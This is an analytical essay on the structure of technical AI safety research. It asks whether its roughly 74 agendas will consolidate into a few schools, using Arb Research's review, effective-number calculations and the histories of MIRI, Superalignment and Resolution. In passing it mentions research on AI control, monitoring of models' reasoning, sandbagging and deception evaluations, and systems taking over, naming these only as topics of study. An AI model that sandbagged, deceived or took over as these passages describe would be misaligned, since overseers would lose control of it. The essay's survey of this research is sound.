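*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post written in reply to Tegmark, sorts work rather than people into two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence later, when people can do it safely. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can support both plans and choose which to work on based on their skills or on which plan needs money. The post argues that Plan 2 gets so much more funding that even people who place more hope in it might do more good by working on Plan 1.

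The post also argues that asking people to pick a side could do harm. Some people work on Plan 2 because they honestly think a halt is unlikely. They often work alongside others who, according to the post, want the status of building superintelligence first and have persuaded themselves that this is the safe choice. If everyone has to pick a side, the honest supporters of Plan 2, who share most of their aims with supporters of Plan 1, may move closer to these colleagues.

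A commenter objected that the plans do compete, because anyone who has given up on stopping the race and trusts their own safety work will want to go faster. This seems right about a company that trains the most advanced models. It applies much less to researchers who study models that somebody else would have trained anyway, and such researchers can work on most of the seventy agendas in Arb Research's review.

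### The calls for pacing in 2026

The camps became harder to tell apart in 2026. AI company employees called for a slower pace of development, and in September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

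Tegmark's test would have put both men in Camp A a year earlier, and their new position is closer to Camp B's. But pacing falls short of the prohibition that the 2025 statement asked for, because a company can slow down for a year and still intend to build superintelligence before its rivals. More people with power now say the race is too fast, but they hold a position between the two camps and haven't joined Camp B.

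Collins's observation that people in a serious conflict form two sides fits some of this. People in Camp B have a large disagreement about whether superintelligence should ever exist, but they have mostly put it aside because they think the danger is urgent.

Other facts fit this account less well. Aaronson described two sides in 2022, before the statements that Tegmark uses to separate the camps, so the use of two names may partly reflect the habits of people who write about disagreements. A petition also divides people only into signatories and non-signatories, however many opinions they hold. If the conflict were becoming more severe, the heads of the companies should have moved further from their critics, but in public, at least, they moved closer. The two-camp descriptions are best read as accounts of a policy dispute, and they don't show how many positions technical researchers hold.

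### Who works on aligning superintelligence

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in a forum post, *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026), that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community does. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working alone. They classed most other safety work, including evaluations, control and policy, as indirect.

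Nguyen and Barnett added that they weren't calling this a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment. They later changed the title, which they thought was needlessly provocative, to make clear that they meant direct work on superintelligence. An earlier forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made a similar complaint and argued that training with human feedback probably won't work on superhuman models, because people can't reliably judge what such models do.

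One commenter on *PSA* estimated that "probably a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, counting research on interpretability, on how training generalises to new situations, and on supervising models at tasks that are hard for people to check. Another asked why ARC's speculative research on explaining networks should count when work that builds on current interpretability didn't.

Arb Research's figure is higher still, at more than 500 full-time equivalents for iterative alignment alone. These numbers differ mainly because people disagree about what would help, so a better headcount wouldn't reconcile them. Suppose 500 people train current models to be honest. Someone who expects the same techniques to work on a superintelligence will count all 500 as working on its alignment, while someone who expects them to fail will count none.

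The disputed premise is therefore that methods that work on current models will also work on superintelligent ones. One commenter gave two reasons why people reject it. The first is that a superintelligence may be so different from today's systems that success with them is poor evidence about it. The second is that people trying to fix today's systems will naturally choose whatever method is easiest now, which may work only because the model is weak. The commenter wasn't sure how much to believe either reason.

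Supporters of the premise appealed to history. One argued that nearly every science since the eighteenth century has grown by trial and error, with the grand theories coming later. Others offered general relativity and stealth aircraft as cases where theory came first, and a long argument about nuclear reactors followed. These examples don't settle much, because the main objection to trial and error is the harm an error could do. A sceptic replied that the only way to experiment on a superintelligence is to build it, and that a failed experiment would kill everyone. If that's true, past successes with reactors or aeroplanes make no difference.

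The premise can also be partly true. Methods might work on the first superintelligent systems but fail on much more powerful ones, and those first systems could then help people align their successors. Another commenter pointed out that Nguyen and Barnett didn't specify in their post whether they meant aligning the first systems or the much more powerful ones.

### How confident people are in current methods

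In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that people could no longer use these methods to get competitive work from a system without the system taking over.

The leader of ARC, one of the field's most theoretical projects, thinks the practical methods will probably be good enough in principle, but he fears that developers will apply them badly. He describes ARC's work as a backup and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC's work assumes that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of models, and a little into fundamentally new methods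 such as ARC's.

A commenter on the post objected that existing methods haven't aligned even today's models, so there was little reason to expect them to work on a superintelligence. Christiano replied that developers could push the existing methods much harder than they do. The commenter then questioned whether there are any "existing techniques" to carry over. As far as the commenter could tell, most alignment work at the companies is ordinary reinforcement learning on examples of good behaviour, and the recent security incidents happened at similar rates regardless of how much a company had invested in alignment.

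Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects other opinions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic stress that nobody has yet tested current methods on systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many of these methods to start failing once models far exceed human ability.

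Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, took a similar position in an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026. He thinks that the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

These people are spread along a range. Christiano, at 20–30%, does not fit naturally into a camp that trusts current methods or one that rejects them. A school needs people who will defend its premise against rivals, but many of the best-known researchers seem more inclined to give that premise a probability.

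### A map of the disputed premises

Technical researchers disagree about other premises too. The table below tentatively maps five of them, based on the published positions of a few prominent people.

| Premise | Accept it or lean towards it | Doubt or reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods will carry over to superhuman systems | Garriga-Alonso; Christiano, at 70–80% | Agent foundations researchers; Greenblatt, for systems far beyond human ability |
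| Developers can fail, learn and try again | Garriga-Alonso, Leike | Yudkowsky |
| AI systems can safely take over much alignment research | The author of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* | Christiano, for conceptual work done in a hurry |
| A full explanation of how a network works is a realistic goal | Olah's circuits group; ARC, as a gamble | Nanda and other pragmatic interpretability researchers |
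| Today's models are already fairly well aligned | The author of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* | Christiano |

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people have "a real shot" at doing so, starting with research whose results they can check by experiment or formal proof. Christiano worries that AI systems' conceptual work will remain superficial, and that people won't have time to decide whether to trust it.

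If these divisions coincided, a person's answer to one question would predict their answers to the others, and the field would have two broad positions. The first two premises seem related, since someone who expects several attempts has less need for a method that works perfectly at the start. Garriga-Alonso accepts both. Yudkowsky rejects the second, and researchers in the agent foundations tradition he founded reject the first. But Leike accepts the second and treats the first as an open question.

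A person's view on the premise about today's models doesn't necessarily predict their views on the others, and being happier with current models doesn't always mean being more hopeful about future ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but says the main problem is still to come. Christiano says modern systems are not aligned with what people intend, but he expects existing methods to be good enough in most cases.

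Technical opinions don't determine a person's view on racing either. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and invested heavily in safety. People can also oppose a pause without agreeing on the technical questions. A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed reasons why well-informed people might oppose one. Some were technical, such as doubting that AI will suddenly become vastly more capable. Others were political, such as fearing that a long pause would become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy.

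The map covers only people who publish their opinions, and a journalist chose some of the quotations. Less prominent researchers might have more consistent views, perhaps because they adopted a mentor's, or might rarely think about these questions.

The divisions coincide most closely around agent foundations, whose researchers doubt that current methods will carry over and think trial and error is too dangerous. This group also came closest to being a school on the earlier criteria. People on the other side of these questions disagree with one another about how good today's models are, how much AI can help with the research, and whether anyone needs to understand a network completely, so they don't form a matching group.

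## How the counting rule sets the number

The same papers on Arb Research's list can give a count of 74 groups in technical AI safety, about 42, or between four and five. The arithmetic is correct each time, but the counting rule differs.

### Counting groups of unequal size

Political scientists have the same problem when they count parties. A parliament with two big parties and one tiny one has three parties, but it works much like a two-party system. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *“Effective” Number of Parties*, wanted to know whether having many parties makes a political system unstable, so they needed a count that gave small parties less weight. People already spoke loosely of "two-and-a-half-party" systems, and the paper proposed a way to calculate such numbers and applied it to 142 elections in 15 West European countries.

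The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If two parties have half the seats each, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the effective number is 2. If three parties have 45%, 45% and 10%, the sum is 0.415 and the effective number is 2.4, close to the informal two and a half. The small party makes little difference because its squared share is only 0.01. The effective number equals the actual number of parties when their shares are equal and is lower when they aren't.

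Taagepera (2005), in *Conservation of balance in the size of parties*, says that the effective number needs a supplement to show how unequal the shares are. For example, three equal parties have an effective number of 3, but so do five parties if one has half the seats, another has a quarter, and the other three split the rest equally. According to a page on the measure at Trinity College Dublin, it shouldn't be used as a stand-in for the actual number of parties. Collins counted whole schools, large and small, so an effective number of 4.5 wouldn't mean that a field had four or five schools in his sense.

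### One list, five answers

The website of the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the number of papers for each agenda on pages such as *Black-box safety*, *White-box safety*, *Theory* and *Evals*. Excluding the entries for companies, which repeat some papers, it lists 74 agendas with 772 outputs. Neither Arb Research nor the website gives an effective number, but anyone can calculate it from these counts.

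If the 74 agendas were equal in size, each would have about ten outputs. The smallest have two and the largest, red-teaming, has 57. The squares of each agenda's share of the outputs add up to 0.0239, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of about 42 agendas.

The same papers can also go under the review's seven top-level headings:

| Heading | Agendas | Outputs | Share | Share squared |
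|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 28.8% | 0.0827 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 26.2% | 0.0685 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 23.7% | 0.0562 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.4% | 0.0071 |
| Multi-agent research | 6 | 62 | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Getting AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 3.2% | 0.0010 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 1.7% | 0.0003 |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% | 0.2222 |

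Dividing 1 by 0.2222 gives 4.5, which is within Collins's range of three to six. But other places to cut the tree are also reasonable.

The website shows the 25 black-box agendas in one flat list, while Arb Research's forum version has subheadings. "Iterative alignment" seems to cover six agendas with 43 outputs, though only two of the six carry its name. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025), which describes another of the six, repeats the theory of change for iterative alignment. Three more subheadings cover model psychology (64 outputs), better data (24) and goal robustness (28). Unlearning, control, safeguards and the monitoring of models' written reasoning appear to stand alone. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), for instance, gives a different theory of change, which is to build defences around an unsafe model.

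Splitting black-box safety this way produces eight groups, or fourteen with the other six top-level headings, and raises the effective number to 6.5. Grouping the four separate agendas with iterative alignment would give ten groups in total and an effective number of 6.0. A few other headings also have subheadings, such as the one for corrigibility under theory, which covers two agendas.

| Grouping | Groups | Effective number |
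|---|---|---|
| Individual agendas | 74 | 42 |
| Subheadings throughout | 54 | 29 |
| Top-level headings, with black-box safety split | 14 | 6.5 |
| Top-level headings | 7 | 4.5 |
| Top-level headings, with black-box and white-box safety merged | 6 | 2.7 |

Merging two groups always lowers the effective number, and splitting a group always raises it. If two groups have shares *a* and *b*, merging them replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², which is larger by 2*ab*, and a larger sum of squares means a lower effective number. Merging black-box and white-box safety, the two largest groups, is enough to take the result below Collins's range.

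The effective number also can't be higher than the number of groups. If an editor chooses seven headings, it can be at most seven, and if three of them hold most of the papers, as they do here, it will probably be between three and six. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has four main areas, so it could never give more than four. Editors tend to choose a handful of headings because readers can take them in quickly. A result of 4.5 therefore doesn't confirm Collins's law, since it would be likely even if the field had no schools or had thirty.

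Grouping the agendas by the thirteen "orthodox" problems they might help to solve gives an effective number of 6.6. This is close to the result for fourteen headings only by accident, because it is calculated from overlapping assignments of agendas to problems, while the other figure is calculated from numbers of papers.

Different editors also put the same work in different places. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts training with human feedback and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, under one heading on teaching models human-aligned objectives. Arb Research separates them, putting constitutional AI under model psychology with other work on written rules for models, and most work on training with human feedback under iterative alignment.

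Errors in the list affect the count much less than the choice of headings does. Removing the two duplicates from the red-teaming entry raises the effective number of agendas from 41.8 to 42.3 and leaves the figure for the seven headings at 4.5.

### Papers are not people or influence

Someone interested in schools would rather count people, which gives very different proportions. Iterative alignment has 43 outputs under its subheading and unlearning has 18, so unlearning accounts for 30% of the pair's outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on iterative alignment and 10 to 50 on unlearning. If unlearning has 30, it accounts for only about 6% of the pair's staff. The effective number for the pair is 1.7 by outputs and 1.1 by people.

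The staff estimates are too vague for a similar calculation across the whole field. For example, the 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimates that 2 to 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization, which is research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

A count of outputs also treats every output as equal. Arb Research notes that OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, documents of about 60 pages that accompany new models. In a list of links, each card counts the same as a short progress report on a forum. The paper that started research on emergent misalignment likewise counts the same as each paper that followed it. An influential school that published little would hardly affect the effective number, and neither would a school of company researchers who mostly wrote internal documents.

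### Why algorithms have the same problem

Kirchner and colleagues produced their five clusters with k-means, a computer method that requires the user to choose the number of clusters. It starts with that many centre points, assigns each text to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. If asked for five clusters, it will normally return five, even if the texts form no natural groups.

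Programs that look for communities in networks usually choose the number themselves. The most popular method looks for the division with the highest modularity, a score for how much more closely people are linked within groups than chance would predict. Suppose a network has *L* links in total. If *l* of them are inside a certain group, and the members' individual numbers of links add up to *d*, the group contributes

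*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²

to the score. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share that would fall there by chance if everyone had the same number of links as before but random partners.

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this method can miss small groups even when they are obvious. If two groups of equal size have one link to each other and each has one link to the rest of the network, the method merges them when each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, where *L* is the total number of links in the network. It can also merge much larger groups if they have more links between them.

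One example is a network of 30 groups of five people, arranged in a ring. Everyone in a group is linked to everyone else in it, and a single link joins each group to the next. Anyone looking at a drawing of this network would see 30 groups, but dividing it into 15 pairs of neighbouring groups scores higher, at 0.888 against 0.876. Each group has 10 internal links, which is below the threshold for a network of 330 links, √(330/2), or about 12.8.

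This happens because the number of links expected by chance between any two groups falls as the network grows. In this ring, chance would produce about 0.7 links between two neighbours, so the method treats the one real link as evidence that they belong together. With only 20 groups in the ring, the expected number would be 1.1, and the method would correctly keep the groups apart. Adding people who have nothing to do with two groups can therefore make the method merge those groups.

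Small schools could easily disappear in this way. In a co-author network with 10,000 links, the threshold is about 71 links. Twelve researchers who have all written papers with one another have only 66 links among them, so the program could merge two such groups because a member of one had written a single paper with a member of the other.

Fortunato and Barthélemy also tested real networks by finding the division with the highest modularity and then applying the same method separately inside each group. A social network of 67 people went from 10 groups to 21, and the nervous system of a small worm went from 4 to 15. They say the second step is not a safe way to find the true groups, because it ignores links between the original ones, but the smaller groups still met the method's definition of a community. They recommend using scores like modularity only to compare divisions with the same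 number of groups. Modularity could then help choose between two ways of dividing a field into five, but it couldn't show that five was the right number.

Later versions let the user set a "resolution" that steers the program toward larger or smaller groups. In *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found that a low setting tends to merge small groups and a high one tends to split large groups. When groups differ greatly in size, no setting avoids both errors, even in some networks where other methods find the groups easily. AI safety probably has this problem, since its agendas range from a handful of people to several hundred.

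*Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) reports that weighting some links more than others can make the limit less severe. In a co-author network, however, someone would have to decide whether ten joint papers should count ten times as much as one, and whether a paper with thirty authors should count as much as a paper with two.

### Divisions that repeat inside each side

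Schools of thought may be hard to count partly because of how scholars in any field divide. In *Chaos of Disciplines*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that scholars split over a few common oppositions, and that these oppositions work at any scale. He compares disciplines to fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole.

Suppose sociologists disagree about whether to use statistics or interviews. Those who choose interviews may then disagree about whether to turn the answers into numbers or read them closely. This is roughly the original argument again, now between former allies. The statisticians can split the same way, between those who want ever larger datasets and those who want to understand each case.

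Similarly, Arb Research's tree separates black-box from white-box work, then repeats the division inside unlearning. Using AI to help align AI is both a top-level heading and an agenda within black-box safety. This repetition may come partly from using the same few labels throughout a directory. But a researcher could well see white-box unlearning as a rival to black-box unlearning when choosing a method, and as part of the same effort when applying for a grant.

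If every side keeps dividing in two, there are two groups after one round, four after two, and sixty-four after six. Someone looking for Collins's three to six schools could stop at four, and someone compiling a directory could continue to sixty-four. Neither would be wrong, because no level gives a more correct number of schools than the others. Collins would answer that only some of these groups reproduce themselves through teachers and pupils. That is a good answer, but it makes the count depend on evidence about who taught whom, which a list of papers doesn't contain.

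Abbott writes about the social sciences and humanities, so the pattern may be weaker in parts of AI safety where experiments can settle a disagreement.

### When a count would mean something

Anyone counting schools should define what counts as a school before looking at the data. They might, for instance, count only groups with a disputed premise and at least two successors. They should also write down when two such groups count as one. Otherwise they can merge or split groups until the total matches their theory, perhaps without noticing.

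The result should also hold when they change settings that have nothing to do with the question. They could vary the resolution, leave out a tenth of the papers at random, or start from a different list of researchers. A count that stayed at five over a wide range of settings would be fairly good evidence that the data contained five groups. The review's tree is not stable in this way, since its effective number falls from 42 to 29, 6.5 and 4.5 as the headings become broader. They would also need to run the same program on random networks, because Fortunato and Barthélemy note that these can have high modularity too.

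Finally, independent kinds of data should produce the same groups of people. Two studies may both find five groups but sort people into them differently. Suppose one study divides 100 researchers into five equal groups by who mentored them, and another does so by whose premises they attack in print. About 4% of all pairs of researchers would be together in both divisions if the two were unrelated, and about 19% if they were identical. Comparing co-authorship with the wording of papers would be a weaker test, because people who write a paper together share its words.

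## Whether dozens of agendas must shrink to a few schools

The argument that technical AI safety must consolidate has four premises:

1. Technical AI safety is one attention space.
2. Its agendas compete for the same places in that space.
3. Collins's law holds for fields of this kind.
4. Enough time will pass for the law to take effect.

If all four premises are true, about six of the 74 agendas on Arb Research's 2025 list can survive as separate positions, and the rest will be abandoned or merge. This conclusion depends on every premise, and people can reasonably doubt each one.

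### One arena or seven

The 2025 list has seven top-level headings. If each covers a separate attention space with room for three to six schools, the whole field can hold 21 to 42 schools.

A limit of six agendas per heading would still cut about half of the field's agendas. Three of the headings have six or fewer, so all 14 of their agendas could stay. The other four have 60 between them, and at most 24 of those could stay.

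The best reply to the objection is that the headings come from a directory, whereas Collins separates arenas by who tries to refute whom. The directory puts agent foundations under theory and iterative alignment under black-box safety, yet agent foundations researchers have spent years arguing that iterative methods will fail. At least on that question, the two headings share an arena. But someone who traces a model's behaviour back to its training data may neither have nor need an opinion about agents that rewrite themselves. The field therefore seems to have more than one arena but fewer than seven.

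### Rivals or layers of defence

Agendas may also be parts of one defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the development of trustworthy systems into specification, design and verification. These are steps in building a single system, so they don't compete. Similarly, a company can protect the same model by filtering its training data, training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its reasoning.

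Layers of safeguards add less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three safeguards. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three 0.1% of the time. If the safeguards share a weakness, so that an attack that beats one beats them all, it still succeeds 10% of the time. One reply to the objection is therefore that agendas with the same weakness are near-duplicates, and a company has good reason to fund only one of them. That would reduce the number of agendas, but the remaining ones would be different kinds of safeguard, not necessarily different schools.

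Another reply is that some lines of work do compete, because some people think one of the supposed layers, control research, does harm. A reader of Arb Research's 2025 review argued that control research increases the danger by making early warning signs less likely. A reader of the 2024 edition thought the field's turn from alignment to control looked like giving up. Someone answered that control widens the margin of safety and lets people get useful work from stronger models, which could then speed up alignment research.

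Most entries on the list don't have such an opponent of their own. Arb Research cites one paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, as a critique of three agendas: evaluations of situational awareness, deception and sandbagging. The paper argues that researchers working on the last two attribute too many human traits to models. This critique, at least, treats several agendas as a single position.

The second premise is therefore the weakest. Agendas compete for money, staff and computing power, but this differs from the competition Collins describes because a funder can end an agenda without refuting anybody.

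### Disputes that experiments can settle

The philosophers Collins studied could argue for centuries because no experiment could settle their disputes, but much of AI safety can be tested by experiment. Researchers soon agreed that emergent misalignment was real, for instance, because other groups could repeat the original experiment.

The reply is that experiments on current models don't settle the field's deepest dispute, which is about what will happen with much stronger ones. Results can also go out of date. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the second edition of Arb Research's survey, warns that today's models may lose whatever safety properties they have, since developers have started to use much more reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in that neighbouring field and attributes this to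 rapid technological change.

So the law might apply to questions that nobody can test yet. On testable questions, agendas will still end, perhaps faster than Collins would expect, because people will agree on an answer and move on. But each answer usually leads to new questions, and new agendas can replace the old ones, so the total needn't fall.

### Too young, and still growing

The field is younger than the thirty years the law requires. Shorter generations in machine learning may make up some of the difference, but many agendas may not last even one generation. In the 2023 edition, one editor wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, apart from very broad categories. He planned to check again in 2028 and suspected that a couple would survive this time.

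If he is right, few agendas last long enough for Collins to count them. The list could stay at about seventy for decades while nearly everything on it changed. The field would not have consolidated, but that would not be evidence against the law.

Money is another reason to doubt that the number of agendas will fall. Collins expects groups that are gaining support to split, and the field's growth should fund many splits. At Arb Research's estimate of 20% growth a year, the field would double in less than four years and be six times as large in ten.

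But the limit depends on how many rivals a person can follow, and growth in staff doesn't raise that number. If a strong school splits in two, the extra school may replace a weaker one. The field can also grow while other lines of work shrink, if most new jobs are in a few companies' training teams.

Given these objections, the law can't be used to predict that seventy agendas will shrink to a few schools, because most agendas aren't the kind of group it limits. The objections don't rule out that prediction for the few groups that have a disputed premise and successors, but there are hardly enough of those yet to exceed the limit.

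### What happened between 2023 and 2025

The raw count of agendas hasn't fallen. The 2023 edition has about fifty entries outside its section on laboratories, the 2024 edition has about forty-five outside its miscellaneous section, and the 2025 edition has 74. The search and the categories also changed, so it's hard to tell from these totals how many agendas started or ended, and individual entries are more informative.

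| Earlier entry | Later editions | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems (2023) | One entry for guaranteed safe AI (2024); a separate one for Scientist AI (2025) | A merger, then a split |
| Prosaic alignment (2023) | Iterative alignment (2024), then several entries (2025) | A new name, then a finer division |
| Social-instinct AGI (2023) | Restored to the 2024 edition after an omission; brain-like AGI safety (2025) | No change in the agenda |
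| Shard theory (2023) | "Descendents of" shard theory (2024); no entry (2025) | Absorbed into other agendas |
| Cognitive emulation (2023) | Cognitive software (2024); on the list of organisations without public output (2025) | Unclear |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (2023) | An entry with one output (2024); no entry (2025) | Perhaps a death |

The first row is the clearest merger. Researchers on both 2023 agendas wanted a system to prove that its actions were safe before it was allowed to take them, and the editor said at the time that he hoped the two would merge. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the combined entry as a "multi-team agenda with some big differences", so the teams may not have agreed on much.

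The second row mostly reflects the editors' choices. They dropped "prosaic alignment" because they thought people should be able to endorse the name of their own field. The 2024 entry for iterative alignment included constitutional AI, but in 2025 model specifications and constitutions had their own entry, with eleven outputs. The staff estimate for iterative alignment fell from "1000+" to more than 500 in 2025. Both figures are guesses and the later entry covers less, so the drop doesn't mean that half the researchers left.

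A list can easily make an active agenda look abandoned. Steven Byrnes worked on social instincts continuously, but the first version of the 2024 edition omitted his agenda. The editors restored it after he mentioned the omission in a comment. By 2025 it had a new name and was under a different heading.

Shard theory is the idea that a trained system's behaviour comes from many small, context-dependent influences, as human behaviour seems to. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, describes a project of four to six people that began that spring. By 2024 the editors thought it had become more of an experimental machine-learning agenda. One of its papers that year was on gradient routing, a way to confine what a model learns to certain parts of the network. The 2025 edition no longer lists shard theory, but it includes that paper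 under unlearning and names two of the same researchers, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, under inoculation prompting.

The 2023 section on theory allows a rough estimate of how common such cases are. Only three of its eighteen entries have the same name in 2025: the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. A count by name alone would treat the other fifteen as having disappeared in two years.

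But matching people and papers by hand shows that seven more agendas continued in some form. They include the two agendas that merged, shard theory, and the Alignment Research Center's work, now listed as heuristic explanations. The other eight have no clear continuation. Five of them had an estimated staff of three or fewer in 2023, so one person changing jobs could have ended them. One was a two-person project on whether a system's abilities might suddenly outgrow its alignment, and it had already published a postmortem.

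This evidence supports counting at most eight of the eighteen theoretical agendas as dead. The real number could be much lower, because Arb Research warns that an omission isn't strong evidence about anyone's work. The official lists of inactive work are shorter. The 2025 "graveyard" has two items, the science of evaluations and half of Meta's FAIR laboratory.

Another list names three organisations that were active but published nothing. One is Coordinal Research, led by Jacques Thibodeau, but elsewhere the same review includes among the outputs a post he co-wrote on the organisation's subject.

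Some entries are new because an existing subject split into several. In 2023 there was one entry for ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct everything a network has learned. The 2024 edition had one entry for a less ambitious version and another for sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for sparse coding. By 2025 there were separate entries for reverse engineering, sparse coding and pragmatic interpretability. The entry for emergent misalignment, by contrast, covered a new subject.

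The AI control agenda has spread to more organizations without splitting, so it is still one entry on the list and its growth doesn't change the count. In 2023 and 2024 it was mainly the work of about ten people at Redwood Research. The 2025 entry also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

### MIRI, Superalignment and DeepMind's interpretability team

MIRI announced a shift to policy in January 2024, and its agent foundations team left later that year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* states that "MIRI is a policy org now" and treats it as out of scope.

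The organisation survived, but it was no longer a place to do this kind of research. The ideas and many of the people remained. In 2023, MIRI was among the funders of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. A year later the editors listed other funders, including a British government research agency that supported Kosoy's work on guaranteed safe AI. They estimated the agenda's staff at three, up from two, and in 2025 it had six outputs.

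Some researchers who had lost their institution even came closer together. In a passage that Arb Research quotes at the end of the 2025 review, Abram Demski describes a decade in which researchers began with a common project and then drifted apart over "matters of taste". In the spring, he writes, his conversations with Scott Garrabrant and others changed, and they seemed to have reached "a shared space". This is only one person's impression, but Collins would expect groups that lose support to unite in this way.

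The next case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The 2023 edition estimated that the team had about 30 staff and that the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised was worth around $100 million. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

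The 2024 edition crossed out the entry name "Superalignment" and replaced it with "Automated Alignment Research". A reader objected that the Superalignment team no longer existed. One of the editors replied that the agenda continued elsewhere, even though its best-known team was gone.

Later evidence mostly supports the editor. In the 2025 review, Arb Research notes "No named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI, but it lists Leike as head of a scalable alignment team at Anthropic and says a team at Google DeepMind works on automated alignment research. The Superalignment team disappeared, its people dispersed, and its central idea spread to competitors. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power also disappeared, which no list of agendas would record.

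OpenAI later closed a team with a similar name, Mission Alignment. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported in February that the company had given the team's members other jobs and made its former leader "chief futurist". The 2024 editors thought the team had something to do with oversight of the whole company. It wasn't a continuation of Superalignment, so its closure shouldn't be counted as the same agenda ending again.

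Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities, but the organisation and its people remained. The team had released some of the main tools for sparse coding. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the team reported negative results from testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave further work on them lower priority. Around the end of 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues set out their pragmatic approach.

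*Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry in the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, says researchers on the new agenda check their progress on test tasks. It names Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Sam Marks, and the 2024 edition listed all three under sparse autoencoders.

This is the best example of evidence changing a research programme, but the evidence persuaded one team and didn't end the method. Sparse coding still had 44 outputs in 2025, compared with three for pragmatic interpretability. The disagreement also added an entry to the list.

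### Sequent and Resolution

In June 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Timaeus is a small group that studies how structure forms in a network during training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described Sequent's plan as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets".

Resolution is the new name of the alignment nonprofit that launched as Sequent. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, the founders discovered that a friend had launched a startup, also called Sequent, about a month before them. That startup works on formal verification, which means proving software correct. The nonprofit changed its name two weeks after its launch. Someone counting announcements could therefore find three new organisations, when there is one alignment nonprofit and one separate startup.

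Resolution's founders say the AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give people confidence, before they train a superintelligence, that things will go well. They want several theoretical and experimental projects, any of which might provide that confidence, and they plan to automate much of the work. They think theory will help with the automation because it gives better ways to decide which directions are worth pursuing.

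Rivals deny this premise, and Resolution may soon be able to train successors as well. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists who agree that alignment research must move quickly, and from experimenters who agree that it needs more rigour. The grant is four times what the same foundation offered in its earlier call for safety research. If the people Resolution hires go on to teach others, a school could form around its demand for confidence in advance. But it's too early to say, and a portfolio of competing bets may never produce a common doctrine.

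The merger doesn't quite fit Collins's view that groups unite when they are losing support, since it came with a very large grant. But Timaeus and the government researchers combined their organisations, not their theories, so a survey of agendas might still have the same number of entries.

### Three meanings of a falling count

A future edition could easily have fewer entries. The editors say in *Methodology* that compiling the list by hand at its present level of detail will eventually stop making sense. Switching to broader categories would lower the count even if the research stayed the same.

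The number could also fall while the editors keep the same rules. Researchers might agree on the evidence and abandon the methods that failed. A few employers might come to dominate the field, so that people work on what those employers want. Or some groups might fail to find successors. These can happen together, but they leave different evidence.

| What to look for | Agreement on evidence | Dominance by a few employers | Loss of successors |
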